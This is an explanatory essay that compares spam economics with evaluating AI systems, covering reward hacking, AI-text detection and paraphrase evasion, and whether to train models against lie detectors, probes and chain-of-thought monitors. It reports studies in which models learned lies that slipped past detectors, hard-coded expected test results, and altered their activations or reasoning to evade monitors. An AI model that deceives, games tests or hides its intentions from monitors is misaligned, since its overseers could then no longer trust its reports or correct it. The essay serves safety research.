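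Attacks that make little profit can still do a lot of harm. The economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in 2012 that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. By their estimates, spam did about $100 of harm to other people for each dollar of revenue.

### Closing the merchants' accounts

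Because spammers depend on sales, defenders can attack more than the message. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the business from the emailed link to the delivered goods, using nearly a billion spam-advertised web addresses collected over three months in 2010 and more than 100 purchases. A seller who lost a domain name could often buy another for less than a dollar, and replacement web hosting was also cheap. Banks were much harder to replace. Three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, and opening an account with another could take days or weeks.

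Soon afterwards, companies whose products were being counterfeited began reporting the merchants to the card networks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, used test purchases to follow what happened when 233 merchant accounts went out of use. If the account had drawn a complaint, the next purchase from that seller went through the same bank about 10% of the time, compared with 36% for accounts without a complaint. The next purchase failed in 21% of the cases with a complaint and 18% of those without.

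Complaints therefore forced most sellers to move but did not put them out of business. Moving was expensive, because banks hold back part of a risky merchant's income against future refunds, and a seller who left could forfeit more than $1 million. The campaign against counterfeit software did more damage, and many of its targets shut down, apparently because the company behind it pursued every new account they opened. The accounts that drew complaints may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the percentages are only a rough measure of the complaints' effect.

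Some of the sellers' countermeasures ran into the payload constraint again. To keep out investigators posing as customers, several online pharmacies began asking for photo identification, and one marketer complained that only about 10% of his orders were being completed. Others replaced brand names with the generic names of drugs, which fewer customers would recognize. Two software sellers kept their accounts at a lower cost by no longer selling the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for a complaint.

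Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017), in *Undermining Cybercrime*, found a similar weakness in vDOS, a paid service that knocked websites offline by flooding them with traffic. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, vDOS turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by conventional means were unlikely to switch.

### A policy with nothing to sell

A spammer's message has to get past the filter and then persuade someone to buy. A policy in training is rewarded on the evaluator's score alone, as if a spammer made a sale with every delivered message. An invented figure may make a summary worthless to its reader, but the reader's judgment doesn't affect the score.

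AI judges have sometimes given passing marks to nearly empty answers. A blank email would also get past many spam filters, but a spammer would gain nothing by sending one.

Spam losses stayed tolerable partly because spam has to carry a payload. An advertisement needs a readable pitch and some way to buy, so filters always have something to look for. If a generator in training is rewarded only for the evaluator's approval, its outputs can drift as far from useful work as the evaluator's errors allow. A forecast of losses based on the spam record will be too optimistic for such a training run.

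A model with an aim of its own would again face the payload constraint. If it hid a security hole in a program for later use, the hole would have to both work and get past the reviewer. Weaker models often failed at this in Engels and colleagues' oversight games. The constraint therefore protects more against a scheming model than against ordinary reward hacking.

### Substitutes for a payload

Developers can add penalties that the training setup lacks. The most common is the KL penalty. In the earlier example, a flaw began in one summary per thousand and earned an extra point. With a KL penalty of β = 0.5 the flaw stayed rare, but with β = 0.1 it spread to most summaries.

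The KL penalty only partly resembles a spammer's lost sales. Disguising a message reduces sales because it makes the message worse, whereas the KL penalty is the same for good and bad behaviors that start out equally rare. A penalty strong enough to prevent invented figures may therefore also prevent an improvement, and developers have to find a suitable β by experiment.

Output that has to work when executed is closer to a true payload. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts lists and tests it on the same 20 lists every time. A program that stores the 20 answers will pass. If the developer generates thousands of new lists for each test, stored answers won't help, and the easiest way to pass is to write a program that sorts.

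That example also depends on honest work being easier than faking it, which isn't always true. Suppose a correct solution earns one point, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and a fake gets past the checker 50% of the time. If failed attempts and detected fakes both earn nothing, faking earns 0.5 points on average and honest work earns 0.3. Deducting half a point for each detected fake lowers the average for faking to 0.25, which makes honest work the better choice.

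On an impossible task, honest work earns nothing and faking still earns 0.25 points. Some of the tasks in the Hugging Face incident were impossible. The developer could give, say, 0.3 points for admitting failure, although a large reward for giving up would weaken the incentive to solve hard tasks. The developer could also increase the deduction for flagged answers. If a fake passes with probability c, the deduction has to exceed c/(1 − c) points to make faking unprofitable on an impossible task. This threshold is 1 point when half of fakes pass and 9 points when 90% do. Honest answers that the checker wrongly flags incur the same deduction.

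A fine for cheating works worst when the evaluator is weak, which is when the developer most needs the fine to work. A spammer, by contrast, loses sales when customers refuse to buy from a garbled advertisement, however poor the filter is.

### Rewriting text without spoiling it

People who want to pass off AI writing as human have to get the text past the detector while keeping its meaning.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), by Sadasivan and colleagues, measured how well rewritten AI text evades detection and how well it preserves the original content. One of the detectors looked for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the generating model leaves in its choice of words. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human texts, repeated automatic rewriting reduced the share of AI texts it caught from 99.8% to below 20%. Human raters judged that 70% of the rewritten passages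 preserved the content well. The researchers note that someone writing a social-media post may tolerate more damage to the text than someone writing a fake news article. They expect the damage to shrink as rewriting tools improve.

The commercial tools that Masrour and colleagues examined did more damage. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether passages were more fluent before or after rewriting. It chose the rewritten version 26% of the time for the best group of tools and under 3% for the worst. A rate of 50% would mean that rewriting made no difference. Some tools also inserted made-up citations, so a student who got past the detector might still fail the essay. The comparison used only 25 passages per tool and an AI judge, and it measured fluency, which is only part of what a writer needs. Still, it suggests that in early 2025 getting past a detector made text noticeably less fluent, and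 that users could greatly reduce this loss by choosing a better tool.

### A limit on every detector

If AI text became similar enough to human text, even the best possible detector would do badly on it. Sadasivan and colleagues made this precise using the total variation distance, or TV. For any set of texts, such as all those containing a particular phrase, an AI text and a human text each have some probability of belonging to the set. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all sets. It is 0 if AI and human writers are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if there is no overlap between what they produce.

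The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The share of AI texts it catches can therefore exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all possible false-alarm rates gives a bound on AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts could then catch at most 25% of AI texts. Catching 90% of AI texts while flagging only 1% of human texts would require a TV of at least 0.89.

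The bound is a theorem, but the forecast that detection will fail also depends on the TV distance between human and AI text shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that it shrank as GPT-2 models got larger, though they acknowledge that the true distance is extremely hard to estimate from samples. The trend may not hold for today's chat assistants, because developers train them to give helpful answers in a consistent style, which can move their writing away from the average person's.

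A developer can also increase TV deliberately by adding a watermark, but the increase may not last. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, a 2023 survey of the field, explains that if rewriting makes watermarked text resemble human text again, the detector will have to either miss more of it or wrongly flag more human writing.

### Many texts from one source

The bound covers a decision about a single sample. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that detectors can often examine several samples, such as all the posts from one social-media account. Unless human and AI text are exactly alike, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of n samples approaches 1 as n grows. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single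 sample, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed.

Suppose that 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts have some feature, which gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2. A detector that classifies a single post by this feature is right 60% of the time. If it classifies an account by the majority result from 25 independent posts, it is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 posts it is right about 98% of the time.

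In experiments on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, Chakraborty and colleagues also found that detection improved with longer texts. Their reply is convincing for a busy account run entirely by a machine. It helps a teacher with one short essay much less, and it weakens if people mix their own writing with a model's. An attacker can also spread posts over many accounts so that no account supplies enough samples. But accounts cost money if each needs a phone number, so a detector that works on collections of posts can make evasion more expensive even when it can't classify individual posts.

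### When indistinguishable output is harmless

The consequences of a low TV differ greatly between contests. Bulk spam that matched ordinary mail would lack the sales link the spammer needs. An AI essay that matches a student's in every respect is still a complete failure for a teacher who wanted the student to write it, because the text doesn't show who wrote it.

| Output | If it matches acceptable output in every respect the evaluator can examine |
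|---|---|
| Bulk advertising by email | Harmless; there is no sales pitch left |
| A forged invoice | Failure; the harm comes from who receives the money |
| A program | Harmless only if it also behaves acceptably after the check |
| An AI-written essay submitted as a student's own | Failure; the origin is what matters |
| A news summary, checked against the report | Success; it is as good as an honest summary |
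| A news summary, read without the report | Unknown; an invented figure looks like a true one |

The two rows on summaries show why the spam case shouldn't reassure developers. When a judge can no longer tell a policy's summaries from good ones, the policy may have learned either to write good summaries or to make errors the judge can't detect.

### Making attacks unprofitable

Security engineers often advise defenders to make attacks unprofitable instead of trying to stop them all. This advice is sound against outsiders who still need something else after their output passes the detector. McCoy and colleagues found that pressure on banks could close businesses that years of filtering had not. A magazine swamped with AI-written stories could apply the same idea by charging $3 per submission, so someone submitting a thousand stories would pay $3,000. The fee would also deter some honest writers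 who can't afford it.

In-house training has no profit for a defender to remove, but the developer sets the reward for each output, so the useful form of the advice is to make honest work score better than an imitation of it. Developers can do that when they can check the actual result, for example by running a program on new inputs. When the judge's approval is the only result, no penalty, however large, applies to a fault that the judge doesn't notice.

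## One developer controlling both sides

A developer can control a model in ways that an email provider can't control a spammer. The developer chooses the model's training data and rewards, and saves copies as training proceeds. It can also retrain the model, restore an earlier copy, replace the model with one that has never encountered the detector, or delete it.

The developer also decides which evaluators to hold out of the model's training. An email provider can run a second filter without blocking anything, to see what the first one misses, but spammers can adapt to that filter once it starts blocking their messages. A developer can act on a held-out evaluator's result without giving the model any feedback, for example by deleting a model that fails, along with anything it had learned about evasion.

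### Discarding failures and training them away

Suppose a developer has a long list of training methods, and only 10% of them produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. Matt MacDermott uses this example, retold in the essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, to argue that discarding models that fail a test is very different from training models to pass it.

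If the developer trains 100 models by methods picked at random from the list, about 10 will be aligned, and 9 of those will pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, 9 will also pass. Half of the models that pass are therefore aligned, so a developer who discards every failure and keeps the first model to pass has a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. The same calculation in odds is

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned) = (10/90) × (0.9/0.1) = 1.

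Now suppose that the developer instead trains the models with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned model that fails the test could pass after a small change. Training will probably make that change. Nearly all 100 models then pass, but only about 10 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. This figure depends on a judgement about where training is likely to go, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic.

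MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Asking strangers in the street to translate a sentence works well because they have no warning, but if a poster offers the money for the translation, the first person to read it can look up the answer.

The example of the 1,000 summaries showed that picking the highest-scoring of many outputs favours flawed ones. A developer who trained 1,000 models and kept the top scorer would have the same problem. The developer MacDermott describes instead sets a pass mark in advance and stops at the first model to reach it, so a longer search doesn't favour models that are better at evading the test.

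A second test of the same accuracy, with independent errors, would raise the chance that a model that passes is aligned to 90%. On average, 8.1 of the 10 aligned models and 0.9 of the 90 misaligned ones would pass both tests. If the second test made exactly the same errors as the first, the same 18 models would pass and the chance would still be 50%. Using two AI judges with similar training would probably give a chance between 50% and 90%.

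MacDermott accepts that discarding models that fail achieves little if too few methods produce aligned models. For example, if only 1% of methods do and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### Methods that fail together

One reader objected that the methods on such a list probably succeed or fail together, because alignment may turn out to be easy or hard in general. Suppose there is a 50% chance that 20% of the methods work and a 50% chance that none do, which keeps the average at 10%. A developer who keeps trying methods until a model passes will then get an aligned model 69% of the time in the first case and never in the second, or about 35% of the time overall.

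Repeated failures are also a reason to doubt a later pass. If the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, the chance that the eleventh is aligned is only about 19%, because ten failures in a row are evidence that nothing on the list works.

Discarding models is expensive too. In MacDermott's original example, 18% of models pass, so the developer should expect to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. A developer who can afford only three training runs has a 55% chance of getting no model that passes. Adding the second independent test makes a pass more meaningful but cuts the pass rate to 9%, or about one model in eleven.

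### When to train on the test

A published reply to MacDermott uses the same odds formula to argue that training on a test is sometimes the better choice. Training on the test can make passing less informative, but it can also change the share of models that are aligned, and the result depends on both effects. Suppose training makes every model pass, which leaves the test useless, but raises the aligned share from 10% to 60%. The developer then does better than by discarding the models that fail, which would leave a pool that is 50% aligned. If training raises the share only to 30%, the developer does worse.

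The reply suggests that training on a test is most likely to help early, while the model is too weak to fake a pass. It also helps more if values formed early tend to last, as when a child learns honesty from rules that an adult could get around. Holding the test back from training makes more sense if the model could already fake a pass when the developer began to reward passing. Some tests should stay out of training because they reward the wrong thing. For instance, a test might score models higher for admitting fewer mistakes, and training on it could favour models that hide their mistakes over those that report them.

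The reply also recommends using failed runs to learn which methods are bad, instead of drawing another from the list. That is sensible when runs are expensive, but the developer then begins to choose methods based on the test's results.

### Lie detectors in preference learning

Neither argument can establish how a real model will respond to a real detector. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this on about 65,000 examples. Each contained background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and its AI assistant either admits or denies this to the company's finance chief. An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted the background information, so it was clear which answers were deceptive.

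Their lie detector was a simple classifier that read a model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They trained it on 5% of the examples, using correct labels. For the rest, they simulated reviewers who preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector exposed it. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. They then trained models, mainly an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, on the simulated reviewers' choices.

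Honesty was not the highest-scoring strategy under these rewards. A model that knew which lies would pass could earn 2 points every time. But a model that lied without knowing this would do badly. If the detector catches a share t of lies, that model's average is

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t,

which is below the 1 point for honesty whenever t is more than one-third. Against a detector that catches 70% of lies, indiscriminate lying earns −0.1 points on average. Much therefore depended on whether training could find the particular lies that pass.

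A model trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model could often get its lies past the detector. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, and those deceptive answers nearly always got past the detector used in training. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of answers were deceptive. Catching about 70% of lies meant wrongly flagging 0.1% of truthful answers, and catching about 90% meant wrongly flagging 1%.

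The KL penalty mattered most with the weaker detector. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a very weak one led to about 90% undetected lies, written in increasingly repetitive language. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty made much less difference. The penalty could favour honesty because the original Llama models had already been trained to be honest, so a less honest starting model might give different results.

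Cundy and Gleave also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on labelled pairs of answers rather than on answers it writes during training. Those models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic levels of detector accuracy. The detector never scored the models' own lies during training, which probably explains why they didn't learn to tailor lies to it.

Much of the models' honesty may be due to imperfect learning. Cundy and Gleave suspect that with the more accurate detector, the reward model failed to learn from the few undetected lies in its data. When they trained a reward model on the true rewards, deception generally increased. A larger model might also learn to evade the detector from fewer examples. The researchers found no clear trend among models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, but they note that developers now train reasoning models with ever weaker KL penalties.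 They recommend using detectors that catch more than 90% of lies, limiting exploration, keeping a strong KL penalty and checking the result with a held-out monitor.

### Evasion inside the model

In that experiment, the detector read the activations of the original model, not those of the model being trained, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote. If a detector reads the trained model's own activations, training could also defeat it by changing those activations.

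FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) examined this danger in programming tasks. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the study, models learned to cheat by writing the expected test results into their code, and training penalised them whenever a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, detected deception. The researchers had trained the probe on a different kind of task. Some models' activations changed until the probe no longer detected deception. Other models wrote justifications for the cheating into their answers. But when both the KL penalty and the penalty for detection were high enough, the models became honest.

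Both studies come from FAR.AI, so they aren't fully independent, but they agree that evasion was neither inevitable nor rare and that the developer's own settings largely determined whether it occurred. A spam filter's owner, by contrast, has no setting that keeps spammers close to their former habits.

### When rewards on reasoning conflict with rewards on answers

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A developer can have a second model monitor the CoT for signs of misbehavior. In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues proposed a way to predict when training will make this monitoring less useful. They split the reward into one part for the final answer and another for the reasoning, and examined how the two relate.

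Suppose a model can pass a programming test most easily by cheating, and the developer penalises any reasoning that mentions cheating. The reward for passing conflicts with the penalty, because the reasoning that leads to the highest-scoring answer is penalised. A reward for writing the reasoning in clear English would probably be unrelated to the reward for passing. In a mathematics problem, a reward for correct steps would support the reward for a correct answer.

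Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that conflicting rewards would make reasoning harder to monitor, unrelated ones would have no effect, and supporting ones would help. In their experiments, conflicting rewards did make monitoring less effective, but they were also difficult to optimise. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* cites a 2025 report by OpenAI that penalising visible bad intent can hide it instead of removing it.

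A developer can sometimes remove the conflict because it also sets the tasks. If it fixes the programming test so that cheating no longer passes, honest reasoning no longer conflicts with a high score. Using a detector to find tasks that need repair is often better than using it to penalize the model, because the model then gets no reward for looking innocent. This works only when someone can identify the loophole.

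### The dispute over training on detectors

Some writers on AI safety think developers should never train on a detector of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts optimizes partly for better thoughts and partly for bad ones that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on tools for inspecting a model's reasoning "the Most Forbidden Technique", because a developer needs those tools to find out when the model is misbehaving. On this view, developers should train only on a model's final outputs. John Wentworth also objects to training on human approval of outputs, since this rewards bad behavior that looks good.

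In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda replies that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and that nobody has shown why rewards may be based on a model's outputs but not on its activations. Rewards based on activations might even account for things that outputs don't reveal, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was in training. Nanda thinks researchers should find out what happens when models are trained this way, but he doesn't claim that the leading developers should start doing it now.

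He also argues that a detector can be beatable and still work, as long as evading it is harder to learn than doing the task honestly, because training tends to follow the easiest path to a higher reward. This is plausible when the model can do the task honestly, but when the task is impossible, evading even a strong detector may be the easier way to raise the reward.

Nanda is more worried about developers who retrain a probe repeatedly during a training run. If the probe stays fixed, a developer can probably train another one afterwards to inspect the finished model. Constant retraining may push the model towards activations that no probe can read. The security advice to keep updating the detector could therefore backfire, although Nanda also expects retraining to make the technique more effective while it still works.

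In a comment on Nanda's essay, Bronson Schoen wrote that the central issue is whether the developer has a held-out detector. A developer who trains on behavior can still inspect the reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning can still inspect the activations. If a developer trains on activations and the bad behavior stops, they may have no way left to distinguish an honest model from one that hides its intentions. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already proved that it causes concealment, which he considers backwards. Nanda agreed that researchers should test for concealment, but replied that activations aren't a single signal, so one kind of probe may fail while another still works.

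*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends training against some strong and varied detectors and reserving others for evaluation. Its evidence includes an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model to hide faults in code. With only one monitor, checking either the code or the reasoning and output, the model's reasoning helped it succeed. When the model trained against both monitors, it couldn't use its reasoning to do better without being flagged by the one checking the reasoning and output. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about models stronger than Claude Sonnet 3.7, the early-2025 model used in the experiment.

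The same essay objects less to training away sloppy work and reward hacking than to training away scheming. If a developer catches a model deliberately working against it, the essay recommends not deploying the model.

The case for a total ban on training models on detectors is weaker than its supporters suggest, since such training has produced honest models in experiments. But none of those experiments justifies using every detector in training. In MacDermott's calculation, a second test has its full value only when its errors are independent of the first test's, and training on one probe could make other probes that read the same activations unreliable. Researchers can measure this by training against one detector and then checking how well the detectors kept out of training still work.

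### Where control fails

A company that sells an AI-text detector controls only the detector. It can't roll back a customer's rewriting tool or stop the tool's users from trying again, so in outside evasion, setting (b), the company is in much the same position as an email provider.

A developer that controls both sides can still lose that control by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error, disclosed in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), that exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples near the end of its training.

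Redwood Research argues that someone who checked 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have caught the larger error. If each input had an independent 8% chance of containing reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 contained it would be above 99.9%. The same check would have found the smaller error only about 1% of the time. Redwood Research also suggests changing a model's reasoning and nothing else, then seeing whether the score changes. Developers can automate that test and run it on far more samples.

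The damage from these accidents is uncertain. Redwood Research says the accidents reduce confidence in what the models' reasoning reveals, but guesses they are not the main reason Anthropic's models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It also notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on monitoring this reasoning.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training can make a model's reasoning harder to monitor even when the reward depends only on the outputs. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Because each answer follows from the reasoning before it, rewarding a safe-looking answer also reinforces the reasoning that made it more likely. The paper proposes two ways to reduce these effects.

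Developers can also make a reserved test less reliable by using it too often. Suppose a developer has a misaligned model that fails the test, and tries 20 small variations on it. If each variation has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, even though none is aligned. Repeatedly using the test to select a model has much of the same effect as training on it.

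This usually happens more slowly than in training. Twenty pass-or-fail results carry at most 20 bits of information, while the judge in the earlier example gave 4.1 million marks in a single run. MacDermott also acknowledges that developers can overfit to a test they use only to choose between models, but says this is much less of a problem in practice than training on the test. A developer can keep a reserved test useful for longer by using it rarely, recording only a pass or a fail, and starting over with a different method after a failure instead of adjusting the same model until it passes.

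### Planning for an opponent who adapts

Security engineers assume that opponents will adapt to any detector that affects them. When one developer controls both sides, this is a good assumption for any evaluator whose results reach the training run, whether by design or by accident. It is too pessimistic for an evaluator kept separate from training, because the model has had no feedback from which to learn that evaluator's errors. The developer of the summariser could train it on an AI judge's marks, then have people with access to the original reports check its summaries before deciding whether to release it. If the summaries fail, the developer can find out why the judge rewarded them, return to an earlier copy of the model and correct the cause.

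Keeping an evaluator out of training prevents training from making it less reliable, but doesn't fix an evaluator that was already poor. A model that can reason about evaluation may also prepare for tests it has never encountered, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did, so a developer can't assume that a model will ignore an evaluator just because the evaluator wasn't used in training.
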